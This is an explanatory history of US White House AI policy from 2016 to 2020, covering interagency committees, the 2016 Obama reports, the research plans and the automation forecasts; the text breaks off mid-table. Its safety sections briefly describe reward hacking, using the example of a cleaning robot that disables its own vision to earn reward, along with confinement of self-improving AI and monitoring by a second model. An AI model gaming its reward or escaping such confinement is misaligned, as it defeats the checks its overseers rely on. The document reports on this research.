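# White House AI policy before the National AI Initiative Office, 2016–2020

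## What was the National AI Initiative Office, and who coordinated federal AI work before it?

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office is the White House office that Congress created to coordinate AI work across the US federal government. It opened on 12 January 2021, eight days before the first Trump administration ended. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defense bill, established the office. President Trump vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode the veto, and the bill became law on 1 January 2021 as Public Law 116-283.

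By the time the office was created, the White House had been organizing federal AI policy for almost five years. The Obama administration set up an interagency subcommittee for AI in May 2016 and published two reports and a national research plan before it left office. The Trump administration added a more senior committee in 2018, a national strategy and an updated research plan in 2019, and rules for agencies' own use of AI in December 2020. The office grew out of those arrangements, and some officials worked on both.

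### The office and its duties

Congress set out the job in one short section, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2020), at 15 U.S.C. 9412. The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, must establish the office and appoint someone to run it. That person has four duties:

- to give technical and administrative support to two committees, one of federal agencies and one of outside advisers
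- to act as the contact point on federal AI activity for agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits and state governments
- to conduct regular public outreach, including to civil rights and disability rights groups
- to help agencies across the government use the technology and expertise that come out of the Initiative, the Act's name for the whole federal program of AI research, education and coordination

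Congress required the office to have "sufficient staff", some of them on loan from other agencies, but did not specify how many. It also asked OSTP for a yearly estimate of the office's costs, with a summary of what each agency would contribute.

The office's duties are roughly those of a secretariat. Section 9412 does not let it give orders to an agency, change an agency's budget or regulate a company. On the day it opened, the White House described a larger role, saying the office would oversee and implement the national AI strategy and serve as the "central hub" for federal coordination. Another part of the Act partly supports that description. It has the president carry out the Initiative through the office, the interagency committee and the heads of agencies, though of these only the agency heads have research budgets.

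In the same announcement the White House listed existing arrangements that, by its account, the Act wrote into law and in several cases enlarged:

- the five lines of effort in the American AI Initiative, the strategy that Trump launched by executive order in February 2019: research investment, access to federal data and computing, technical standards, the workforce, and work with allies
- the Select Committee on AI, formed in 2018, which became larger and permanent
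- the National AI Research Institutes, which the White House and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced in 2020
- regular updates to the national research plan
- work on technical standards, to which Congress added a framework for assessing AI risk
- priority for AI in federal data and computing, to which Congress added a plan for a National AI Research Resource that would offer both to researchers
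- an annual total of federal spending on AI research

White House staff wrote that list in the administration's last days, and every item on it starts in 2018 or later. The research plan dates from October 2016, but the list includes only the updates that began in 2019. The subcommittee that carried out the Select Committee's decisions was formed two years before the committee.

The office still existed in law in April 2026, when section 9412 was still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted it among ten federal AI oversight and advisory groups in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GAO's entry mostly restates the statute and names no director, so it is weak evidence of how active the office was. By October 2026, President Trump had given the job of coordinating the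 government's engagement with AI to a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

### The White House machinery around it

The National AI Initiative Office is part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress founded OSTP in 1976 to give the president "scientific and technological analysis and judgment" on major federal policies, according to Blevins (2023), *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. For 2027, the administration requested just under $8 million and 33 full-time positions for OSTP, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). OSTP is too small to run its own research programs, so it borrows staff and brings together agencies that have the money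 to run them.

Federal agencies usually coordinate their science and technology work through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level council created by executive order in November 1993. Its members include the president, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large science programs. Its committees and subcommittees do the detailed work under written charters.

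The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates computing research across 23 member agencies. Its working groups each cover one field and try to keep the agencies funding that field informed of each other's plans. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more direct power than any of these bodies because it prepares the president's budget and issues management guidance that agencies must follow.

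A president can steer all of these bodies by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order cannot appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained over 100 requirements for agencies, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it reaches an end date set by Congress. Under the 2020 Act, the president's duty to carry out the Initiative lapses in January 2031, according to GAO. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) shows the committee preparing to reauthorize the Act. In June 2026 the committee advanced a bill to amend it, which AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) tracks.

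Executive orders can also remain in effect after their purpose is gone if nobody revokes them. Trump's 2019 order still requires the Select Committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which OSTP told GAO no longer exists. An NSTC committee is the least secure arrangement, since the council can create one on its own and let it lapse when its charter expires. Until 2021, every body that coordinated federal AI policy depended on such a charter or an executive order.

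### The machine learning subcommittee, 2016–2017

The Obama White House announced the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence on 3 May 2016. Its charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 slide deck by Michael Garris. Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), co-chaired the subcommittee. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, shared the chair with the State Department and OSTP.

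The subcommittee advised the White House and the NSTC on federal AI efforts, coordinated the use of AI in government operations, and supported NITRD's coordination of research. It helped agencies with policy questions such as testing, standards, education and privacy. It was also to bring AI into federal efforts to diversify the scientific workforce, publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, and report on how the government and the private sector were using AI.

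Nineteen departments and agencies belonged to the subcommittee, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration, along with seven White House units. Because the Departments of Labor, Education and Justice were members, the subcommittee could consider the effects of AI as well as the research. Its main product was one of the 2016 reports. A separate NITRD task force wrote the research plan.

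The subcommittee's fate in 2017 is less clear. Garris's slides show its co-chairs still planning to coordinate the research plan's recommendations under the new administration. Its charter then expired in July. In May 2018 OSTP wrote that the "existing" subcommittee would continue as a "community of practice" for federal AI researchers, a more modest role than its 2016 charter gave it. A few weeks later NITRD called it "recently reconstituted". Most likely it carried on informally after its charter expired, and officials then revived it under new leaders. GAO treats it as one continuous body founded in May 2016.

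The 2016 research plan noted that NITRD had no working group for AI, although AI research cut across many of its member agencies. The task force behind the plan was temporary, so for about twenty months after October 2016, the government had a national plan for AI research but no dedicated NITRD group to coordinate the spending.

### The 2018 summit and the Select Committee

The Trump administration held its first large public event on AI, a White House summit called "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry", on 10 May 2018. O'Brien (2018), in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Trump had said little, if anything, about the subject, and that executives and researchers were coming to press officials for investment and for policies that would not displace workers. Representatives of 38 companies attended, according to Purdue University's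 *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018).

The fullest account of the summit is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). More than 100 people took part. One set of sessions covered research, the workforce and regulation, and another covered individual industries, including agriculture, finance, health care and transport. Michael Kratsios, deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, hosted the summit. He said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and promised to regulate lightly.

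Kratsios also noted that in August 2017 he and the director of OMB had told agencies to prioritize machine learning and autonomous systems in their research spending, and that the president's budget request for 2019 named AI as a research priority. OSTP added that unclassified federal spending on AI and related research had grown by over 40% since 2015, though part of that growth occurred under the Obama administration.

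At the summit, Kratsios announced a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence under the NSTC. OSTP's reason was that agencies were spending billions of dollars a year on AI and related technologies and would need to coordinate more closely to get more from that money.

In the charter, the National Science and Technology Council gave the committee the purpose of advising and assisting the council in making federal AI research more effective and productive. It had five functions:

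1. help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research and keep each other informed
2. identify priorities that cut across agencies, including research critical to national security, and recommend options to the administration
3. encourage agency programs and partnerships that would strengthen competitiveness, growth and job creation
4. look for ways to improve federal datasets and to open data and computing to outside researchers
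5. coordinate with other NSTC committees and help clear the documents that interagency groups produce

The three co-chairs came from OSTP, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The other members were the undersecretaries responsible for standards at Commerce, research at Defense and science at Energy, the director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and representatives of the National Security Council, OMB and the federal chief information officer.

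The committee's members were far more senior than the 2016 subcommittee's and came from far fewer agencies and offices. Labor, Education, Justice, Transportation and Health and Human Services had no standing seat, though the co-chairs could invite other agencies as needed. The committee's five functions did not include privacy or workforce diversity, which had both been among the subcommittee's functions in 2016. The change shifted federal AI coordination toward research, defense and economic competition.

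The committee was advisory. Its charter let it recommend, encourage and identify, but it had no money to distribute and no power to overrule an agency. Its influence came from its members, several of whom ran large research budgets, and from OMB's participation. Under the 2020 Act, OSTP remains a co-chair, but the other co-chair now rotates each year among Commerce, NSF and Energy, so DARPA no longer co-chairs the committee.

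### How the three tiers worked

The committee first met on 27 June 2018. According to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On*, members reviewed the state of government AI research, including a new supercomputer at the Department of Energy and the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They also divided work among the groups under the committee. That day, OSTP and the Select Committee approved a new AI working group inside NITRD, which NITRD presented as carrying out a recommendation of the 2016 research plan. Defense One reported that the members "established two subcommittees", but the machine learning subcommittee dated from 2016, and NITRD already had a subcommittee of its own.

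The result was a structure of three tiers:

| Body | Who sat on it | Main work | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Committee | Agency directors and undersecretaries | Strategy and research priorities | NSTC |
| Machine learning subcommittee | Deputies and assistant directors | Planning and carrying out the committee's decisions | NSTC Committee on Technology, while serving as the Select Committee's implementation arm |
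| NITRD AI working group | Representatives of the agencies that fund computing research | Technical coordination of AI research investment | Machine learning subcommittee and NITRD Subcommittee |

The lower two bodies each had two reporting lines. This helped the working group by connecting AI to the rest of federal computing research as well as to the White House's priorities. The subcommittee's new leaders came from OSTP, NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy. They no longer included the State Department, which had helped chair the subcommittee in 2016.

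The second meeting, on 30 November 2018, shows most clearly how the tiers worked. It dealt mainly with the administration's plan to update the 2016 research plan. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), members discussed a summary of public comments on the old plan and ways to track whether agencies carried out the new one. They then gave instructions to the subcommittee and to the working group, which was to draft both the revised plan and the tracking method. The updated plan came out in 2019.

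Members also reported on their agencies' recent work, such as a DARPA campaign on the next wave of AI technology and an NSF program giving researchers access to cloud computing. In its account, OSTP does not credit the committee with starting any of these agency programs, so in its first seven months the committee itself mainly produced a working group and a set of drafting instructions.

### Lynne Parker and Michael Kratsios

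Two officials connect these bodies to the office that opened in 2021. In 2016, Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who headed NSF's division of information and intelligent systems, and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, co-chaired the NITRD task force that wrote the first research plan. Matheny sat on the Select Committee two years later. Henry Kautz, who held Parker's old post at NSF, and Jeff Alstott, a program manager at IARPA, co-chaired the 2018 working group.

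Parker later served as OSTP's assistant director for AI, on loan from the University of Tennessee, according to *Lynne Parker*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy site. By February 2020 she was deputy US chief technology officer, and MeriTalk quoted a letter in which she and Kratsios reported on the first year of the American AI Initiative. She became the founding director of the National AI Initiative Office in January 2021 and stayed at OSTP into the Biden administration, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*. The new office had to support the interagency committee responsible for updating the national research plan, the original version of which Parker had helped write.

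Kratsios had unusual freedom at the start. He was in effect Trump's science adviser until Kelvin Droegemeier took that position in January 2019, so he had no science adviser above him at OSTP when he announced the Select Committee. He was US chief technology officer when the National AI Initiative Office opened. He and Parker both returned to OSTP in 2025. Parker joined in January and, FedScoop reported, announced her departure that August. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP's director on 25 March 2025, so the 2020 Act requires him to appoint the office's head.

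## What did the Obama White House conclude about AI in 2016?

The Obama White House set out its conclusions about AI in two reports in late 2016. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by its machine learning subcommittee, came out on 12 October and covers regulation, fairness, safety and the technology's long-term future. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, written by staff from five White House offices, followed on 20 December.

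Officials expected AI to do a lot of good. They thought existing regulators could handle most of its risks and that fears of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should not drive policy. They expected most of the harm from automation to fall on low-paid workers.

### The workshops and the 23 recommendations

Between 24 May and 7 July 2016, OSTP co-hosted five public workshops with universities and professional bodies on law and governance, social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and social and economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended. *White House OSTP Report* (Wright and Hager, 2016) described the social good workshop for the Computing Community Consortium, one of its co-hosts. The workshop's themes were urban computing, the environment, health and public welfare, and all four reappeared in the October report.

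OSTP also asked the public for written comments and received 161 responses. Respondents included Boeing, Google, the US Chamber of Commerce and several groups worried about superintelligence, among them the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) show how widely the respondents differed.

The subcommittee made 23 recommendations:

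| Addressed to | Numbers | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, or the government as a whole | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 13, 16, 17, 20–23 | Open data for training AI, technical experts in senior posts, long-term research, modern air traffic control, fair and tested decision systems, monitoring of AI abroad, and policies on diplomacy, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons |
| Department of Transportation | 7, 9 | More sharing of safety data, and rules that bring automated vehicles and drones safely into the transport system |
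| White House and NSTC bodies | 4, 10, 14, 15 | A network of government AI practitioners, regular reports on AI progress, a workforce study and a follow-up report on jobs |
| Companies, schools and professionals | 1, 12, 18, 19 | Use of AI on social problems, progress updates to the government, ethics teaching and a mature field of AI safety engineering |

None of the 23 recommendations proposed a new law or regulator, and agencies were free to ignore them. Agencies' ability to respond varied widely. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor's was $14 million.

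### Regulation: start from the existing rules

Cars, aircraft and many other products that contain AI already have regulators. The subcommittee therefore advised agencies to start from the rules they had and work through three questions:

1. Which risks does adding AI to the product reduce, and which does it increase?
2. Do existing rules already deal with those risks, or do they need adapting?
3. If a new rule would raise costs or slow down a useful product, can the agency lighten it without making the product less safe or the market less fair?

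Most people who commented on regulation agreed that broad rules for AI research or practice would be a mistake at that point. Obama favored a slightly more active approach. In a Wired interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, he said the government needed to be "involved a little bit more", partly so that regulations would reflect widely held values.

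The subcommittee's main example was the self-driving car. Automated cars could eventually prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on US roads each year by removing driver error. But they add a new risk, because software has to make decisions that people make by judgment, such as whether to cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash.

These situations are rare, but so are fatal crashes. US roads had about one death per 100 million miles driven, which makes safety hard to prove by driving alone. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a better than one-in-three chance of covering its first 100 million miles without a death.

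The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already set vehicle standards and could recall unsafe cars. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation built on those powers by giving manufacturers a 15-point safety assessment, offering states a model policy, and explaining how the agency could use exemptions and recalls for automated cars. It also discussed new powers it might seek later. Recommendation 7 addressed a gap in the evidence, since carmakers had nothing comparable to the ways commercial airlines shared data on incidents.

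This approach works best where a regulator already exists. The subcommittee did not set out equivalent steps for a risk that falls outside every agency's rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published in December, described one possible case, software that screens job applicants, and suggested that the government might need to explore new legal protections.

### Fairness and safety

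The subcommittee's discussion of fairness draws on a controversy over software that some judges consult when they set bail or sentence defendants. In May 2016, ProPublica published evidence that one such tool produced racially biased scores. The subcommittee used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show how software can be biased even when its programmers are not.

Suppose a website trains a model to detect false names. People who invent names often choose fanciful ones, so the model learns that a first name is probably false if nobody else on the site has it. That rule may work well across the whole population.

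As an illustration, suppose the site has 100,000 users, of whom 500 belong to an ethnic minority with its own first names. Within each group, any given name belongs to about one person in 1,000. A typical majority name then has about 100 holders, so almost nobody in the majority has a unique name. But about 60% of the minority users, or around 300 people, have a name that nobody else on the site has, and the model wrongly flags them.

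The errors come from the minority's small size. Nobody singled out its names, and the data accurately represent the population. With ten times as many users in the same proportions, fewer than 1% of the minority would have a unique name.

Two recommendations covered the use of AI in important decisions about individuals. Under Recommendation 16, agencies that use AI this way should take "extra care" that the systems work and are fair, and should test them. Under Recommendation 17, agencies that fund such systems in state and local government should review the terms of their grants to ensure that the products are transparent enough and backed by evidence. Recommendation 17 is more practical because an agency can enforce the terms of a grant. Neither recommendation defines fairness or sets a test for it. Government-wide rules on agencies' own use of AI came only in December 2020.

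On safety, the subcommittee relied heavily on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. It quoted the paper's five problems, which all concern an imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
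- **Scalable oversight:** it has to decide what to throw away, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out new ways to mop, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in a factory, and some of those habits are dangerous in an office.

In Recommendation 19, the subcommittee asked AI and safety professionals to develop AI safety engineering into a mature field, as engineers had done for aircraft and power plants. It could only encourage them to do this, since they did not work for the government.

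### The argument about superintelligence

The October report also takes up the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines are far beyond human understanding or control. The NSTC's Committee on Technology gave its assessment in a few sentences, which amount to this argument:

1. General AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, is at least decades away.
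2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified. They are to deal with today's security, privacy and safety risks and to fund research on longer-term ones.
3. Fears of superintelligence should therefore have little effect on current policy.

Most specialists who commented thought General AI was decades away. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told OSTP that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. The subcommittee added that AI has a long history of overoptimism. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

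But the subcommittee also cited evidence that should have made it less confident. In one survey of AI researchers, half of the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the report's cover letter, which called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The subcommittee reasonably described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain. It also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which applies to its own forecast too.

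Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee, returned to the subject in January 2018 in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He argued that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) reports that he also used the example of computer chess, where ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion but a weak reason to doubt General AI, because chess programs overtook every human player through steady improvement.

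Most of the argument depends on the premise that the right policies are the same either way. If this is true, when General AI arrives hardly matters for policy.

The report's approach to General AI had a surprising amount of support in 2016. MIRI, one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, had recommended against broad regulation and asked for technical research on safety and control. After the report came out, it called the recommendations on General AI "reasonable". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had popularized the subject, proposed four research topics, two of which also appear in *Concrete Problems*. Google, writing mainly about present-day products, endorsed that paper.

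In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Bill Hibbard (2016) argued that officials had underestimated AI and so had recommended too little. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyze powerful AI systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such a program would be hard to justify by the risks of 2016 alone, so the case for it depends on whether the fears about future AI are justified.

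The best reply to Hibbard is that a detection program would have found little in 2016. The government could reasonably wait, as long as it watched for warning signs and was ready to change course. That seems right, but it depends on someone actually doing the monitoring.

People who expect superintelligence soon and people who expect gradual change still agree on a good deal. In November 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits, more government capacity to track AI, and steps to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring. The last measure addresses a risk well beyond the privacy and safety risks of 2016.

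Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Some policies make sense under one view but not the other. Restricting the most powerful models to a few companies could be sensible if superintelligence is close, but it would concentrate power for little benefit if it is not.

In *Apocalyptomania*, Don Howard defends a similar conclusion, that the fears should have little effect. He argues that if we give human extinction an infinite negative value, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every benefit, and we could never approve any new technology. That is a fair objection to infinite values, but a worried official doesn't need them, because a small chance of a very large finite loss can justify spending a lot on prevention.

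In *Beneficial Precaution*, Edward Rubin asks what policymakers should do when some specialists predict a catastrophe, others dismiss it, and outsiders cannot follow the dispute. The Committee on Technology sided with the majority of specialists. Following the majority is a reasonable way to pick the most likely outcome, but it does not settle how much to spend on protecting against an unlikely catastrophe.

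### The forecast and the milestones, ten years on

In their October 2016 cover letter, White House officials called General AI by 2036 "very unlikely". In the cover letter of the December report, they changed this to "unlikely" without giving a reason. The 20-year forecast period is now half over.

As of December 2026, general-purpose models can write complex software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. They still fail at many ordinary professional jobs, so they do not clearly match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The forecast could therefore still come true, but "very unlikely" now looks much too confident. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written at the AI Futures Project in 2025, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and so before 2036.

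The subcommittee had also asked researchers what signs would show that General AI might be approaching. Their answers fell into three groups.

- **Broader, less structured tasks.** The example was a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person. Chat assistants and software agents now handle a very wide range of loosely defined work on a computer. Household robots are still far behind them.
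- **One method in place of many.** In 2016, AI relied on separate methods for different problems. A single network design, the transformer, now underlies most leading systems for text and many for images and speech.
- **Specific technical challenges, above all transfer learning.** This means using what a system learned in one task to learn another faster. In the subcommittee's example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish would apply its knowledge to Chinese–French translation or to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models could do all of these by the early 2020s. They learn from text in many languages at once, so they do not follow the example to the letter, but they have the broad ability that it describes.

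Two of the three signs have clearly appeared, and the other has appeared in software. Recommendations 10 to 12 were meant to make sure the government noticed such signs. The subcommittee was to report regularly to senior officials and keep the list of milestones up to date, the government was to monitor AI abroad, and companies were to tell it when a milestone was close. In a Wired interview quoted by MIRI, Obama similarly said there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence.

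There is little sign that the monitoring took place in this form. The subcommittee does not seem to have published a new list of milestones before its charter expired nine months after the report, though it may have briefed officials privately. The closest equivalent to recommendation 12 was President Biden's short-lived 2023 order, which required companies to report on their most powerful models.

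The subcommittee also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial labs more secretive. This has happened, and the leading companies now publish few technical details of their best models.

### Automation and jobs

The December team reported two very different estimates, 47% and 9%, of the share of US jobs that automation could threaten over the next decade or two. They differ mostly because the researchers used different methods. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University reached the 47% figure by asking AI experts which whole occupations machines could feasibly take over. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reached the 9% figure by looking at the separate tasks within each job. Many jobs combine tasks a machine could do with tasks it could not, so the OECD researchers expected far fewer jobs to disappear completely.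 For comparison, about 6% of US jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, and new jobs usually replace them.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers then sorted Frey and Osborne's results by wage:

| Typical hourly wage of the occupation | Figure for automation risk |
|---|---|
| Under $20 | 83% |
| $20 to $40 | 31% |
| Over $40 | 4% |

The team describes these figures in its text as shares of jobs that would come under pressure, but labels them on its chart as median probabilities of automation. A median probability of 83% for low-paid jobs does not mean that 83% of those jobs could be automated. On either reading, the risk falls steeply as pay rises, and the OECD researchers found a similar pattern for education. They estimated that 44% of workers without a high school diploma held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree.

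The council itself estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs. For each of six groups of drivers, it judged what share of jobs was at risk, based on how much of the work was not driving. It counted only 30–40% of school bus drivers' jobs because those drivers also look after children. It counted 80–100% of the jobs of heavy truck drivers, who make up more than half of the total. The estimate leaves out any new jobs, and the council warned that the changes could take decades.

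The team recommended investing in AI, educating and training workers, and helping those who lose their jobs. Its main proposals were:

- a sixfold increase in federal spending on job training, from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, which would pay for another 2.5 million people to retrain each year
- two free years of community college
- 26 weeks of unemployment insurance in every state, with up to 52 more where unemployment is high
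- wage insurance that would replace up to half of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job
- a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* argued against replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, because policy should help people find work rather than assume that they never will. Many of the report's proposals needed approval from Congress, and the administration had only a month left in office. A court had already blocked the administration's new rule on overtime pay.

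Later research has challenged the ranking by wage. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much of each occupation's work large language models could speed up, and found that higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed. The December team had expected creativity and judgment to protect skilled workers in the near term, but AI became good at writing and programming before robots could clean well.

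Exposure does not always lead to job losses, but there are early signs of them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied US payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady.

Driving has changed more slowly than one might expect from the council's figures. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, but human drivers still haul nearly all of the country's truck freight.

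## What research did the 2016 and 2019 plans tell agencies to support?

The 2016 and 2019 research plans listed goals for the whole federal government and left each agency to decide what to fund. A NITRD task force wrote the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which came out alongside the October report on AI's future. In June 2019 the Select Committee published an update that kept the seven original strategies and added an eighth.

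The 2016 and 2019 plans asked agencies to support long-term research, including work on ethics and safety. Federal spending on AI research then grew, but there is little evidence that the plans caused the growth.

### Research that industry was unlikely to fund

Companies were already investing heavily in AI by 2016, so the task force aimed federal money at work that companies would probably neglect. Some research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it but no single company can earn enough to justify the cost. The task force had in mind research that might take decades to pay off, and uses of AI without a large consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection.

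The task force's main example of research that was slow to produce results was deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Researchers laid its foundations in the 1960s, and it needed at least 30 more years of work before it became widely useful. The task force also cited Siri, which grew out of DARPA-funded research on a digital assistant for military use. A company formed in 2007 to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2010. These cases show that federal research can lead to useful technology, but the task force picked them with hindsight, so they are little help in choosing which risky research to fund next.

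The plan had seven strategies:

1. Invest in long-term research, from the theory of why machine learning works to robots and computer chips.
2. Find better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Study AI's ethical, legal and social effects, and design systems that take account of them.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build public datasets and test environments for researchers.
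6. Develop standards and benchmarks for measuring AI systems.
7. Find out what AI research workforce the country needs.

The task force did not rank the strategies or suggest how to divide money among them. One of its examples of people and AI working together came from a 2016 contest in detecting breast cancer. The best AI system had an error rate of 7.5% and a pathologist had one of 3.5%, but combining their predictions cut the rate to 0.5%.

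Strategy 1 includes research on General AI as a long-term goal. The White House was therefore encouraging agencies to help create General AI while seeing little need to plan policy around it. These positions are compatible if General AI is decades away, but harder to reconcile if it arrives sooner.

The 2016 plan ended with two recommendations. The first was for agencies to work through NITRD on a framework for coordinating their AI research, and for NITRD to consider forming an AI working group, which it formed in June 2018. The second was for NITRD to study the AI research workforce, because no official data on it existed. The 2019 update repeats that no such data exist and does not mention a completed study.

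### Ethics and safety in the 2016 plan

Strategy 3 starts from the premise that people will expect AI systems to follow the same laws and social norms as everyone else. The task force asked for three lines of research:

- **Fairness and transparency.** Researchers should design systems whose decisions people can interpret and check for bias. They should also study how far engineers can build fairness into a system at all.
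- **Ethical behavior.** Researchers should look for algorithms that they can verify against laws and norms. They should also assemble training data with examples of good behavior in hard moral cases.
- **Ethical architectures.** One proposed design has a second system that monitors the first and judges whether its actions are legal and ethical. Another relies on safety engineering to prevent harm, and a third uses logical rules to limit what the system may do.

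The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that building ethical values into AI systems would be very hard, because ethical principles are often vague, differ between cultures, and are difficult for engineers to turn into software. Its task force wanted methods for resolving conflicts between values, but left open who should decide which values to build in.

Some of these ideas later became common practice. Developers now train chatbots on examples that people have judged good or bad, and many use one model to check another's output. Companies did much of that work because customers want chatbots that behave well. The task force seems to have underestimated what industry would fund in this part of the plan.

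Strategy 4 covers safety and security. The task force gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- They work in settings too complex to test completely.
- Their behavior can change as they learn after release.
- The goals that programmers give them may not match what the programmers intended.
- Their performance often depends on how people respond to them.

The task force wanted systems that can explain their results, especially in fields like medicine, where a doctor has to justify a diagnosis. It also wanted better verification, which checks that a system meets its formal specification, and better validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. A system can match its specification and still fail its users if the specification is wrong. Designers cannot foresee everything a system will encounter if it runs by itself for long periods, so it might also need to detect,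 diagnose and repair its own faults.

Security research was to cover attacks specific to AI. An attacker might contaminate the data a system learns from, or slightly alter an object so that the system misidentifies it.

The last part of Strategy 4 deals with long-term safety and value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match those of people. It is only two sentences long. The task force said that AI systems might eventually improve themselves by rewriting their own software, and it asked for research on four safeguards:

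- self-monitoring, in which a system checks that its behavior still fits its designers' original goals
- confinement, which keeps a system from getting out while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This request was unusual for a government research plan in 2016, and it showed that the task force took the possibility of self-improving AI seriously. But the last two safeguards can conflict. If a system learns the wrong values, guaranteeing that its values never change makes the mistake permanent. The task force did not discuss this problem, although it had listed mistaken goals among its four reasons for concern.

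### How officials updated the plan

In August 2018 the administration told the Select Committee to revise the 2016 plan. NITRD published a request for information on 26 September, asking whether the seven strategies needed to change, and received nearly 50 responses. Agencies also did their own reviews. Several respondents endorsed each strategy and nobody asked to remove any, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019).

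That is only weak evidence that the priorities were right. OSTP's broader request in 2016 had drawn 161 responses. Many of the groups that responded in 2018 do research or represent researchers, and they had little reason to ask for fewer kinds of federal funding. Six of the 22 members of the 2019 writing team, including Lynne Parker and Michael Garris, are also credited in the original plan.

The team put a shaded "2019 Update" box at the top of each of the seven strategies and kept the 2016 wording below it, with minor edits. It left out the original case studies and the two recommendations. Almost everything new is in the boxes and in Strategy 8:

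| Strategy | What the team added in 2019 | Example of agency work it listed |
|---|---|---|
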